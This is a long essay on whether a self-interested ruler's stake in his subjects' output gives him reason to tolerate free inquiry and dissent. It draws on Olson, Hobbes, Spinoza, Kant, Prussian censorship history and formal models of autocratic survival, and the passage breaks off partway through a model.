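# Whether a ruler's interest in productive subjects protects free inquiry and dissent

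## A ruler's stake in what his subjects produce

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler who expects to tax a country for many years gains from keeping its people safe and productive. In this argument the ruler cares only about himself, so his subjects' protection does not depend on his kindness. But some subjects also want free inquiry, the freedom to investigate any question and publish the answer, including questions about who should rule and what is valuable. Some want to dissent, to disagree openly with the ruler, whether by complaining about a tax collector or by denying the ruler's right to the throne. Does a ruler's interest in output also give him a reason to leave these people alone?

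Olson took his problem from a village monarchist in southern Italy, whose remarks the political scientist Edward Banfield published in 1958. The villager thought monarchy the best government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson disliked the conclusion but could not deny that a king who owned the country would have an incentive to look after it.

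### From plunder to taxation

The argument starts with a society that has no government. A band of fifty or a hundred people can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a population of a million, a person who helps keep order bears the full burden of doing so but receives about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone contributes. Armed men then take what they can. Olson uses the term "roving bandits" for those who plunder one place and move on to the next. Their victims have little reason to produce or save, so the bandits find little to steal.

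Olson developed his answer while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory but also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the large roving force of a bandit known as White Wolf. Most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left. Olson explains this preference by describing Feng as a stationary bandit, one who settles in a territory and taxes it regularly. A stationary bandit gains by taking only part of what people earn, so that they keep earning. He keeps other thieves out because he cannot tax what they steal, and he forbids murder and maiming because the victims pay him taxes. For the same reason, he pays for other public goods (goods that benefit everyone in the territory) when they raise taxable income by enough.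 Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

Which projects a ruler will fund depends on what Olson calls his encompassing interest, the stake he has in a country's total output because he takes a large share of it. Suppose he collects one third of any added income and is considering three projects that each cost a million dollars. A harbour would raise national income by six million, so he would collect two million, and he builds it. A road would raise income by three million and return exactly what he spent. A drainage scheme would raise income by two million. He refuses it because he would collect only about 670,000 dollars, although it would leave the country a million dollars better off.

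If national income is Y(G) when the ruler spends G on public goods, and his share of that income is t, he keeps tY(G) − G. He keeps spending until one more dollar brings him back exactly one dollar, which happens when that dollar raises national income by 1/t. With a share of one third, he stops when the last dollar spent adds three dollars to national income. He therefore forgoes spending that would have added between one and three dollars to national income for each dollar spent.

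The ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would discourage so much work and investment that he would collect less. If that point comes at one third, the last dollar he collects lowers national income by three dollars, the reciprocal of his share. He would have received one of those three dollars in tax, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that also earned a third of national income in the market would lose a second dollar from its own earnings, so it would stop at a lower rate. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved the general result in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, and showed that a majority with a large enough share of market income would take nothing for itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

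In a review of *Power and Prosperity*, Olson's posthumous book, the political scientist David Woodruff (2001) pointed out that this reasoning does not require a majority. A small clique that earned enough of the country's market income would show the same restraint. I think this damages the argument as a defence of democracy. It also matters here because such a clique could in principle supply ideal roads and courts while allowing no opposition newspaper.

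### Why the ruler must expect to stay

All of this holds only if the ruler has a long time horizon. His time horizon is how far ahead he counts gains and losses, which depends on his patience and his chance of staying in power. Suppose a mill would sell for 1,000 silver coins and earns its owner 100 a year, of which the ruler takes a third. If he expects to be gone within a year, he can collect 33 coins in tax or seize the mill and sell it for 1,000. If he expects to reign for forty years, the tax comes to more than 1,300 coins, ignoring interest, and other people keep building mills, which they would stop doing if they saw him seize one. A ruler who doesn't expect to stay in power behaves like a roving bandit. This is why Olson says subjects have good reason to be sincere when they say "long live the king". He also gives dynasties qualified approval, since a king who cares about his heir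 looks further ahead.

Even a patient autocrat has trouble getting the full benefit of what his subjects could produce. He can promise never to confiscate anything, but he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to it. His subjects also know that he may fall, or that his successor may be less patient.

This part of the theory has decent evidence behind it. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, 1996) found that property and contract rights are more secure the longer an autocrat has held power. The study used past tenure as a stand-in for expected tenure because coups become rarer with time. The chance of an attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in the second and below 10% in most years after the sixth. Respecting property may itself help rulers last longer, which would bias the result, but Clague and colleagues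 expected the bias to run mainly the other way, since an insecure ruler often survives by seizing assets to pay his soldiers and allies.

A study in eastern Congo comes closer to an experiment. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) examined villages under the FDLR, a notoriously brutal armed group of Rwandan origin. In 2007 and 2008 the group collected about 500 dollars a year per village in poll tax and only about 83 dollars from pillage, and it ran courts in nearly all of these villages. In 2009 Congolese and United Nations troops made it impossible for the group to keep taxing them. Its pillaging there then rose by 350%, from a low base, and did not change in the other villages. One former fighter told interviewers, "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay." The group had weak ties to the population, so kindness probably does not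 explain its earlier restraint. The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2025), warns governments that stopping rebels from taxing people can push the rebels into robbing them.

What these groups protect also depends on what they can tax. Sánchez de la Sierra found in *On the Origins of the State* that when demand for coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines and guarded them, because coltan is too bulky to hide. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for gold rose, they settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings.

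These studies measure theft, taxation and the security of property. They do not measure whether a villager could criticize the men with guns.

### Liberty as a source of revenue

In the bare model, a ruler values a liberty only for the revenue it brings him. If letting engineers publish raises national income by nine million dollars, a ruler with a one-third share gains three million. He gives no weight to how much the engineers value publishing, or to whether what they write is true, except where its truth makes something work better. Even a ruler who took all of any increase in income, and so would build the road and the drainage scheme, would have no reason to allow a liberty that added nothing to income.

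Olson's model also treats a ruler's time in office as independent of his policies, as Debs (2010) notes in *Economic theories of dictatorship*. That simplification may be tolerable for a harbour, but it is much less so for a newspaper, which can raise revenue and also help to bring the ruler down. In later models, the ruler weighs these two effects against each other.

Olson did write about free speech, but in his account of democracy. He says a democracy cannot last if individuals, "including the leading rivals of the administration in power", lack free speech and security for their property and contracts. His main economic argument for democracy is that the courts and respect for law and individual rights that it needs to last also make property secure. On the political side, Clague and colleagues say that elections can continue only where people may speak and campaign freely, form parties,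 demonstrate peacefully and live without fear of arbitrary arrest.

Olson does not say that an autocrat's interest in revenue supplies any of this. In his account, democracy and its rights arise from a stalemate in which no leader is strong enough to make himself the next autocrat. After England's civil wars, for example, the rival groups settled for a Parliament that included them all, and protected themselves from one another with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. Clague and colleagues mention in a footnote a dictator who tolerates a free press while he feels secure, but they say this does not make him a more democratic ruler and do not explain why he would do it. Olson's point about broken promises seems to apply here too, since an editor who relies on the ruler's word to print criticism has no more protection than an investor who relies on it to build a mill.

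The argument from property to speech has two difficulties. It holds that prosperity requires secure property, secure property requires independent courts, and independent courts protect critics, so a far-sighted ruler should want the whole package. First, the package includes the rule that a government leaves office when the law requires it, and a ruler who accepted that would no longer be an autocrat. Second, Woodruff objects that Olson gives no grounds for thinking rights come in an indivisible bundle. One can easily imagine a country that protects private property and forbids people to denounce it. Woodruff also observes that the United States Constitution did nothing to protect the property and contract rights of slaves or married women, so even a government that needs some rights for some people can withhold them from others.

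Olson's account of history does not settle the question. He credits stationary bandits with much of the progress of civilization between Sargon of Akkad and Louis XVI. In a note he concedes that many of the most remarkable advances came from places that were not dictatorships, such as Athens, the Dutch Republic and Britain after 1689. He explains those advances by secure individual rights, chiefly rights to property and contract. Freer debate may also have contributed, but his article does not try to separate the two effects.

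### Five kinds of inquiry and dissent

A ruler who cared only about revenue and his own safety would view some kinds of free inquiry and dissent very differently from others, so it helps to separate five of them.

Technical research is the easiest kind for a ruler to support. Better seed or a better engine raises the income he taxes, and since Olson's autocrats also want military power and prestige, he may spend more on weapons research or a famous observatory than the revenue justifies. The findings seldom threaten him, but research needs things that can, such as universities, foreign correspondence and experts whose standing does not depend on him. Research is also often slow to bring in revenue, and a ruler who expects to fall next year will not wait for it.

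Reports on officials' failures can save a ruler money directly. Olson's posthumous book, as Woodruff describes it, uses the Soviet Union as an example. Factory managers hid what their plants could produce, and planners learned the truth partly from suppliers and customers who complained. Over time the subordinates learned to cover for one another, and planners lost this source of information. Woodruff disputes the history, arguing that such collusion was already common under Stalin, but planners would still have needed the complaints. But a ruler can hear complaints privately and punish the official. If they appear in print, readers may notice that every district has the same complaint and conclude that the fault lies higher up.

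In policy debate, people argue about what the government should do as well as report what went wrong. Debate can expose a bad plan before the money is spent, and people may comply more readily with a decision they had a chance to discuss. He and Warren (2017) argue in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* that rulers can use public deliberation to gather information and win approval without giving up the power to decide. Chinese officials choose the topics and try to keep discussion from spreading to others. What officials accept can change. When He proposed citizens' juries on petitions at a Beijing workshop in 2005, the idea was dismissed as too idealistic, yet several local governments later set up juries of that kind. People who have learned to argue about a budget may also ask who should control it, which is a risk for the ruler.

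Political organizing, which includes forming parties and holding demonstrations, offers the ruler the least, and he may even see it as a drain on revenue. By Olson's reciprocal rule, a lobby that represents one percent of a country's income has reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains. A ruler who wants revenue therefore has an economic reason to oppose organized interests, in addition to the political reason that an organization that can run a campaign can also replace him.

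Open-ended inquiry into values and the right to rule is the hardest kind to price. It may change what a society wants over centuries, but no treasury could count the result as expected income. It can also harm the ruler even if it organizes no one. Olson observes that autocrats like to claim divine right or the consent of their subjects, and a historian or philosopher who examines such a claim may find no basis for it. This kind of inquiry also matters most to the long reflection, a proposed long and safe period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

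Clague and colleagues help explain why words can threaten a ruler who has an army. An officer obeys an autocrat largely because he expects the other officers to obey, and they reason the same way. The ruler's power therefore depends on what people expect of one another. Private contempt for him may change nothing, but open criticism that goes unpunished can show every officer that the others have doubts too.

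The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, have a term for the things that make this sort of mutual discovery easier. Coordination goods are public goods that greatly affect the ability of political opponents to coordinate but have relatively little effect on economic growth. They list four types:

- political rights, including free speech and the rights to organize and demonstrate
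- wider human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and freedom to travel
- a diverse and largely unregulated press, which carries information between groups that might find a common cause
- accessible higher education, which teaches people to communicate and organize and enlarges the supply of possible rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs contrast these with public transport, health care, primary education and national defence, which a ruler cannot restrict without substantially affecting growth and public opinion. An autocrat who wants both revenue and safety will therefore try to make political coordination difficult while leaving economic coordination easy. They add that saving money is not the motive, since jamming a radio station and broadcasting propaganda in its place can cost more than leaving it alone.

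Their definition includes the empirical claim that these goods do little for growth, which they later examined using data from about 150 countries. The claim is more plausible for protest marches than for universities, which train both a ruler's engineers and his opponents. He cannot easily admit one group and exclude the other.

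## Hobbes, Spinoza and Kant on whether a secure ruler can allow free argument

More than three centuries before Olson, Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about the ruler's interest in *Of Common-Wealth* (1651), the second part of his *Leviathan*. He observes that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, since a ruler's strength depends on theirs. In the same chapter he argues that the ruler should control what subjects teach and print. Baruch Spinoza and Immanuel Kant took the opposite view of speech and tried to persuade rulers that free argument was safe and even useful to them. Kant had Frederick II of Prussia in mind, so the years after Frederick's death offer a rough test of Kant's claims.

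### Hobbes on governing opinions

Hobbes, writing during the English civil wars, imagines people who agree with one another to obey a single man or assembly, the sovereign, so that they can live in peace and defend themselves. He argues that anyone with a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign decides what peace requires. Because people act on their opinions, he concludes, the sovereign must govern opinions too, which means deciding what doctrines are fit to teach, who may address a crowd and on what occasions, and who examines books before publication. As evidence he cites England, which he says would never have fallen into civil war if most people there had not come to believe that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the sovereign powers.

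An obvious objection is that a dangerous doctrine may be true. Hobbes answers that a doctrine contrary to peace can no more be true than peace can be contrary to the law of nature, by which he means the rules of reason that require people to seek peace. This answer may work for doctrines about what people ought to do, but not for facts. If a historian discovers that the king's grandfather forged his title to the throne, the finding is true even if publishing it could start a war.

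Hobbes also claims that a new truth never breaks a peace, however roughly it is introduced. People who would take up arms over an opinion were already at war, and had stopped fighting only because they feared one another. If that is right, a sovereign who has established a real peace has little reason to fear or suppress new truths. The argument shows at most that the sovereign may decide how much speech to allow, and a strong sovereign could decide to allow a great deal. It also leaves subjects with no answer to a sovereign who protects his reputation in the name of peace, because Hobbes makes him the only judge of what protects the peace and forbids anyone to accuse him of injustice.

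### Spinoza on speech and sedition

Spinoza claims on the title page of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that refusing people the freedom to philosophize destroys the peace of a republic, and he defends the claim in chapter 20. Like Hobbes, he thinks peace requires subjects to give up the right to act on their own judgment and to leave lawmaking to the sovereign. But he holds that a sovereign's rights extend only as far as its power, and that no sovereign has power over what people think. He adds that most people cannot keep their thoughts to themselves, even when they need secrecy.

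Spinoza then argues that when a ruler tries to silence his subjects, greedy people and flatterers comply but educated and upright people resist. The ruler ends up exiling or executing the subjects he can least spare, and the executions make martyrs. Spinoza considers a law against an opinion nearly useless anyway, because people who hold the opinion cannot obey the law and people who reject the opinion do not need it. Where the law does silence people, they learn to think one thing and say another, which ruins the good faith that government depends on. He also argues that science and the arts need free judgment, and he credits Amsterdam's wealth to its freedom. Before trusting a man with goods, people there ask only whether he is rich or poor and whether he usually deals honestly.

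Spinoza sets limits on free speech. A subject may speak against the authorities if he speaks from reasoned conviction, without fraud, anger or hatred, and does not try to change anything on his own authority. Spinoza calls him a good citizen if he shows that a law is unreasonable, submits his opinion to the authorities and obeys the law in the meantime, but a rebel if he accuses the authorities of injustice and stirs up the people against them. Spinoza also treats a few opinions as seditious in themselves, such as a subject's belief that the sovereign has no rights over him, or that nobody need keep promises, because he thinks anyone who maintains such an opinion cancels the agreement to obey.

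This allows technical research, religious disagreement and much policy debate, but not an opposition campaign. A philosopher who concluded that no existing government has a right to obedience would seem seditious too, however calmly he argued. In practice, the authorities would decide whether a critic had spoken out of anger.

Spinoza's argument about suppression also has a gap. He shows that a ruler cannot control thought, but the ruler may not need to. His officers will probably keep obeying as long as those who despise him cannot find out how many others do. Spinoza thinks a nation of people who hide their opinions will decay. A ruler might accept that decay, and Spinoza offers no way to compare it with the danger of letting people talk.

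Spinoza says that Amsterdam protected merchants of every sect, but his own precautions suggest that he did not count on the city to protect him as the author of his book. The title page names a Hamburg publisher, although the book came out in Amsterdam. According to an encyclopedia article that Akarinohon hosts, he also stopped the printing of a Dutch translation in 1671, because a version for readers without Latin could have put him and his friends in more danger.

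### Kant's ruler with an army

Kant was a professor at Königsberg and a subject of Frederick II when he wrote *What is Enlightenment?* for a Berlin journal in 1784. He defines enlightenment as people's release from a self-incurred habit of letting others think for them. He says it requires only the freedom to make public use of one's reason, by which he means writing as a scholar for the reading public. He allows the state to tightly restrict the private use of reason, which is the reasoning a person does in a post entrusted to him.

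Kant uses these terms in an unusual way, to distinguish the roles in which people speak, as his examples show. An officer must not debate an order with his superior, but he may publish an essay on the army's mistakes. A clergyman must teach his congregation the creed of his church, which hired him on that condition, but he may argue in print that parts of the creed are wrong. If he came to think the creed contrary to religion itself, he would have to resign. A citizen must pay his taxes, and the state may punish an insolent complaint when they fall due, because it could spread disobedience. The same citizen may publish an argument that the tax is unjust. Kant is more permissive here than Spinoza, who is wary of anyone who accuses the authorities of injustice before the people.

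Kant also gives the ruler self-interested reasons to allow free argument. A monarch can judge his own government by reading what his subjects write about it. Kant adds that a government that restricts religious debate misunderstands its own interest, because Prussia's example shows that such freedom does not threaten public peace.

Kant adds that only a ruler who is himself enlightened and has a large, disciplined army can let his subjects argue about anything they like, as long as they obey. He thinks a republic would not take the risk. He does not explain why, but his reasoning is probably that an army secures obedience whatever people write, while a state that relies on its citizens' agreement suffers when they argue against its laws. Kant calls this paradoxical, because a people with less civil freedom gets more room to think. Later formal models make the link between a ruler's security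 and his tolerance more precise.

Kant expects free thinking to change this arrangement. It gradually makes people capable of freedom, he says, and eventually changes the principles of government, which then finds it advantageous to treat people as "more than machines". This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that argument is harmless. It gives a ruler who hopes to leave absolute power to his heirs a good reason to forbid argument early, though a ruler who welcomed the change would have nothing to worry about.

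Kant's claim about republics was doubtful even when he made it. EGO (2013), an online history of Europe, dates the first substantial success of the campaign for a free press to England in 1695, and puts France and Germany considerably later. Sweden issued an ordinance on the freedom of writing and printing on 2 December 1766. Nordin (2018), in *From seemly subjects to enlightened citizens*, argues that it would never have appeared without the politics of Sweden's Age of Liberty, when parliament held most of the power. Neither country was a republic, but in both an assembly had taken much of the king's power, and Kant's reasoning seems to depend on that feature. The Dutch Republic fits his claim somewhat better, given Spinoza's caution about the translation.

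### What Frederick allowed

Kant called his time "the century of Frederick", after Frederick the Great of Prussia. In *Zensur, öffentliche Meinung und Politik in der Berliner Spätaufklärung*, a study of censorship in Berlin, Tortarolo (1991) shows that publications in Prussia were not entirely free under Frederick, contrary to what the French liberal Benjamin Constant wrote in 1814. Tortarolo also rejects the view that writers had no freedom at all.

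Frederick kept censorship laws throughout his reign. In 1747 he ordered the Academy of Sciences to examine every book and journal before printing, but gave up when publishers and academicians resisted. In an order of July 1749, the *Publicatio Edicti*, he explained that he had found it necessary to bring back book censorship. Under the new law, the *Edict, Wegen der wieder hergestelleten Censur*, a bookseller who knowingly sold foreign books that offended religion or good morals faced a fine of ten thalers.

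But enforcement was lax. The censors did the work on the side for very little pay, and one accepted the post in 1759 after hearing that nobody had submitted a single sheet in a year. The publisher Friedrich Nicolai told an official in 1775 that in thirteen years he had never dealt with the censors or even heard of the 1749 edict. He pointed out that one royal censor wrote for his journal. Frederick pardoned almost every bookseller the courts convicted, and was often the best customer of those who got into trouble.

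He was stricter with newspapers, and in 1750 told a censor to remove anything offensive, especially on public affairs. In 1752 he ordered the public burning of books by Voltaire. In 1783 a physician named Uhden started a fortnightly paper for Freemasons, with a print run of 500. It covered mystical themes that supporters of Berlin's official Enlightenment disliked. Leading Freemasons complained to the minister Hertzberg, who had the paper stopped. Uhden protested that he had printed nothing the edict forbade. Tortarolo thinks he was right about the edict, but this didn't help him, because press freedom in Prussia depended on trust between the government and writers who shared its outlook.

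Some of this tolerance was plainly in Frederick's interest. When he had Prussia's laws revised in the early 1780s, his government thought an open discussion of them useful, though Carmer, the responsible minister, worried about publications that would only confuse the public. The risk was also low. Hunter, in *Kant’s Political Thought in the Prussian Enlightenment*, points out that the public Kant wrote for consisted of university-educated pastors, jurists, professors and bureaucrats, many of whom worked for the state or the church. Letting them argue in learned journals was much safer than letting soldiers or peasants organize. Stopping them would also have been hard, since the government had learned in the 1750s and 1760s that it could not supervise all printing without the cooperation of writers and publishers.

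### What his successor withdrew

Frederick died in August 1786, and his nephew succeeded him as Frederick William II, inheriting the army, the taxes and the loyal reading public. Toleration should have continued if a secure ruler's interest had been enough to sustain it.

It lasted less than two years. Johann Christoph von Wöllner had gained a strong hold over the new king before he took the throne, according to CCEL's *Woellner, Johann Christoph*, and in July 1788, as head of religious affairs, Wöllner issued a decree in the king's name. Wöllner's *Edict on Religion* promised that nobody's conscience would be coerced as long as he kept his particular opinions to himself. Wöllner complained that clergy were reviving old errors under the much-abused name of Enlightenment, and threatened to dismiss any who taught them. Kant agreed that a clergyman must teach his church's creed while in office.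 But Wöllner forbade clergy to spread such errors in their office "or in some other way, publicly or secretly", which took away the scholar's freedom to publish that Kant had thought essential.

A censorship edict followed in December. The study site Lernhelfer quotes a German pun for its aim, which was to curb a press freedom (*Preßfreiheit*) that was degenerating into impudence (*Preßfrechheit*). Tortarolo judges that the edict hardly changed the law, but Frederick William appointed new censors who took a different view of their task.

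This is the best evidence that the earlier freedom had depended on who applied the rules. Writers had much less freedom once different men applied nearly the same rules. The French Revolution later made the authorities harsher, but it cannot have caused edicts issued before it.

The theologian Karl Friedrich Bahrdt mocked the religious edict in a play and went to prison for it. He was released after a year, and NCAC's *The Religious Edict (play)*, an entry in an archive of censorship cases, reports the common belief that the king's chief minister wanted to avoid making him a martyr. If so, the minister had reached the same conclusion as Spinoza about public punishment.

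The government dealt with Kant more quietly. He published *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* in 1793, and in October 1794 he received a royal reprimand that threatened him with punishment if he published further on religion. Kant promised, as His Majesty's loyal subject, to stop lecturing and writing about religion. A theologian in Göttingen then offered to publish one of Kant's essays where Prussian censors could not reach it, but Kant refused because he thought this would break his promise. In the preface to *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he says he had told only his closest friend about the order. A secret threat had silenced the country's most famous philosopher on religion for about three years without making him a martyr, a possibility Spinoza's argument does not account for.

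When the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself free of his promise. He had made it as the king's loyal subject, and he chose that wording so that the promise would bind him only while that king lived. Sorensen and Proops argue in *Kant and the King* (2024) that the phrase about loyalty was not part of what he promised, just as someone who guarantees guitar strings "as your devoted fan" must still honor the guarantee after he stops being a fan. On their account, Kant made a lying promise. Whether or not they are right, Kant had obeyed, as his own rule required, and that rule gave him no remedy against a king who would not let him argue.

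### Interest or character

Hunter, in *Kant's Religion and Prussian Religious Policy* (2005), sees no change of policy here. He argues that the attempt to censor Kant grew out of Prussia's long-standing method of keeping peace between churches. The state recognized several public confessions, left private belief free and restricted public attempts to convert people. On this account, rationalist theologians broke the settlement by campaigning for a religion of reason. If Hunter is right, Prussia's rulers did have a steady interest in toleration, but because it kept the peace, which is close to what Hobbes recommended. That can explain why both kings kept censorship laws, but not why Nicolai could go thirteen years without meeting a censor.

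Frederick William may have misjudged his interest, as Kant said of intolerant governments in general, but he had his own view of what that interest was. In the religious edict he declares that an evil man without conscience can never be a good subject, and that the new teachers were robbing millions of comfort on their deathbeds. A ruler acts on what he believes will keep his subjects loyal and productive, and no war or loss of revenue led the king to change this belief in time to help Kant. A ruler's true interest is weak protection for his critics if he can be wrong about it for a whole reign.

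Denmark's freedom from censorship was even briefer, lasting three years. In 1770 Johann Friedrich Struensee, physician to King Christian VII, became the country's effective ruler. His first decree abolished censorship completely, and many pamphlets followed.

So the Prussian case mainly supports the part of Kant's statement that requires the ruler himself to be enlightened. The army may have been necessary for Frederick's tolerance, but Prussia still had the army in 1788, and this did not preserve that tolerance.

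Kant's later proposal relied more on an institution. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), he accepts in *The Conflict of the Faculties* that a theological faculty may have to teach state-approved dogmas, but gives the philosophical faculty the official function of examining every view. Pasquarè (2021), in *University, Republic, and Morality*, notes that commentators commonly treat the book as a retreat to conservative positions. It does seem to claim less than the 1784 essay, which gave the freedom to argue to anyone who could write for readers. A faculty with a recognized duty to criticize might outlast a sympathetic king, but only if his successor respected its charter, which Kant could not ensure.

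## Models of a ruler who weighs output against staying in power

Spinoza's argument does not compare what a ruler loses by silencing people with the danger of letting them talk. The two can be compared in a small model, made here as an illustration. It does not come from the literature, although the published models share its main idea.

### When a liberty pays

Suppose a country produces output Y each year and its ruler takes a share s of it. He discounts future income at a rate r, so a patient ruler has a low r. Each year he also runs a risk p of losing power, after which he gets nothing. The value of his rule today is then

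V = sY / (r + p)

If his revenue is 100 million a year and r and p are both 5%, his rule is worth a billion, or ten years' revenue.

Now he considers a liberty, such as letting newspapers criticize his officials. It would raise output by a fraction g and add d to his yearly risk of losing power. His rule would be worth sY(1 + g) / (r + p + d), which is more than before only if

g > d / (r + p)

Suppose the liberty adds two percentage points to the risk of losing a rule worth a billion. That costs the ruler 20 million a year, so output must rise by 20% before he gains. A more patient and more secure ruler, with r at 2% and p at 1%, has a rule worth about 3.3 billion. The same added risk costs him 67 million a year, so he refuses the liberty unless output rises by 67%. His longer time horizon makes him less tolerant because he has more to lose. In Olson's theory, a long horizon also gives a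 ruler his reason to protect his subjects' property.

In this model, the ruler's share of output, s, cancels out of his decision whether to allow a liberty. Allowing it costs him no money but puts his revenue at risk, and a larger share increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. A ruler who takes half of all output is therefore no more tolerant than one who takes a tenth. Olson's encompassing interest does matter for a harbour, because the ruler pays the whole cost and collects only his share of the benefit, so a larger share gives him more reason to build it.

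These results depend on how the liberty affects the ruler's risk. Adding two percentage points would triple the secure ruler's risk, from 1% to 3%, which may be unrealistic if his army is loyal. If the liberty instead multiplies each ruler's existing risk by 1.4, the insecure ruler's risk still goes from 5% to 7%, and he still needs a 20% rise in output. The secure ruler's risk rises only from 1% to 1.4%, so he needs just a 13% rise. Under this assumption, security makes a ruler more tolerant, as Kant expected a large army to do.

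The two rulers differ in both patience and security, so it helps to vary these separately:

| Discount rate (r) | Yearly risk (p) | Rise in output needed if the liberty adds 2 points of risk | Rise needed if it multiplies risk by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 29% |
| 5% | 1% | 33% | 7% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 13% |

A more patient ruler is less tolerant of a liberty whether it adds a fixed amount to his risk of losing power or multiplies the risk he already has. A more secure ruler is less tolerant in the first case and more tolerant in the second. The more realistic assumption probably depends on the liberty. A legal opposition party might create a danger where there was none, while complaints about tax collectors might only worsen an existing weakness.

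A liberty that helps research may raise the growth rate rather than raise output only once. If output grows at a rate n, smaller than r + p, the value of rule is sY / (r + p − n). The liberty benefits the ruler only if it raises the growth rate by more than d. This condition does not depend on the ruler's patience or security, except that a secure ruler may face a smaller d. It is hard to meet if d is two percentage points, since growth would have to rise from, say, 2% a year to more than 4% and stay there for as long as he ruled.

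The model relies on many assumptions: the ruler cares only about revenue, output responds at once to the liberty, the liberty does not change the share of output he can take, and he cannot grant it for a few years and then withdraw it. The model also assumes that prosperity itself does not affect his subjects' willingness to keep him, and that he values nothing after his fall, including his own life, his heirs and his country. If he expected a comfortable exile, he would have less to lose and would tolerate more liberty. If he expected execution, he would tolerate less.

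Another assumption is that all his income comes from his subjects' output. Suppose he also receives oil money equal to his tax revenue. The liberty doesn't increase the oil money, but he would lose that money too if he lost power, so the gain in output needed to make the liberty worthwhile for him rises from 20% to 40%. The share of output he takes then matters again, because a ruler who taxes more heavily depends less on oil.

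In *When is a State Predatory?*, the political scientist James Robinson uses a model to show that a regime may be more likely to prey on its country the more encompassing it is and the more it values the future, contrary to the conventional view. In a later version, Robinson (2001) explains that public investment is productive but also helps people outside the ruling group to contest power. Rulers underinvest most where holding power brings large benefits, natural resources are plentiful, and the population has few of the skills that would make the investment productive. Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, applies the argument to speech, arguing that dictators restrict civil liberties and the spread of information to stay in office, even when this reduces their own consumption.

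### Suppressing or appeasing potential rebels

In the small model, the added risk d is assumed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, derive it from ordinary people's decisions about whether to rebel. Their leader depends on a winning coalition, the group whose support he needs to stay in power, which might be a few dozen generals or half the population. He can reward them with private payments and with public goods, which here include coordination goods such as free speech and a free press. Coordination goods make a revolt more likely to succeed, but in this model they also make people more productive, which raises tax revenue.

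People outside the coalition stay at home as long as

(chance that a revolt succeeds) × (gain from a new regime) ≤ cost of rebelling

A leader can be safe from revolt whether he provides few public goods or many. If he provides few, people would gain a lot from a new regime but have little chance of getting one. They could probably overthrow a leader who provides many, but they have little reason to. He is in danger between these extremes, where people have enough freedom to organize and enough grievances to want to.

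Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this with a country of 10,000 people. A leader with a coalition of fewer than 39 people, or of more than 662, faces no revolt even if he ignores the threat. Their formula implies that a revolt would succeed about 35% of the time at the lower limit and 96% at the upper. A leader between these limits must change policy. If his coalition has up to 494 members, he cuts public goods until a revolt looks hopeless, and if it is larger, he expands them until people are content. For liberties, this suggests that a small opening can endanger a ruler more than a large one, so he may refuse every modest reform even if a sweeping one would leave him safe.

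Suppression also benefits the leader in a way that the small model leaves out. It shrinks the economy and his tax revenue, but it makes his supporters more dependent on private payments. They would lose these payments if a rival took over and chose other supporters, so they become more loyal and accept less, which lets the leader keep more of the remaining revenue.

Oil and foreign aid make suppression more likely. The leader receives this income whether or not his subjects are healthy, informed and free to work together, so he loses less by restricting them. Rebels also have more to gain from taking power, which makes him more afraid of them.

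Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They treated a threat as growing if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had on balance become more frequent over five years. They measured the public goods that help people organize with an index built from a civil liberties score, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. When the threat was growing, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10% of national income predicted an index about a fifth of a standard deviation lower five years later in countries with the smallest coalitions. It made no significant difference in countries with the largest coalitions. The results were similar with the civil liberties score alone.

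They add in a note that health measures did not depend on oil and aid in this way. This is evidence for distinguishing coordination goods from other public goods, because it suggests that a ruler with oil money restricts his subjects' freedom to organize more than he neglects their health.

The data support the link between oil and restrictions better than they support the explanation for it. If fear of revolt drove the restrictions, oil should have mattered much less where unrest was declining, but its estimated effect there was at least as large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put more weight on a joint test of oil and aid, which was not significant for countries with declining unrest in their main analysis. Their measures also overlap, since a general strike counts as a sign of both a threat and freedom of assembly.

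### Rulers who block growth

Prosperity, like liberties, can threaten a ruler. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why kings and landowners who could have taxed railways and factories sometimes tried to stop them. They attribute this to the political replacement effect, the tendency of innovation to make an incumbent easier to remove. A new industry may enrich a ruler's rivals or cause unrest in unexpected places. A ruler who knows which regions are dangerous can concentrate his soldiers there, but after a large economic change he may have to spread them thinly across the country.

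In their model, as in the small one, a ruler gets nothing after he falls. He decides whether to adopt an innovation that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. They are less willing to keep a ruler who refuses to innovate, but innovation also reduces the cost of replacing him. He adopts it when

α × (chance of surviving if he adopts) ≥ chance of surviving if he blocks

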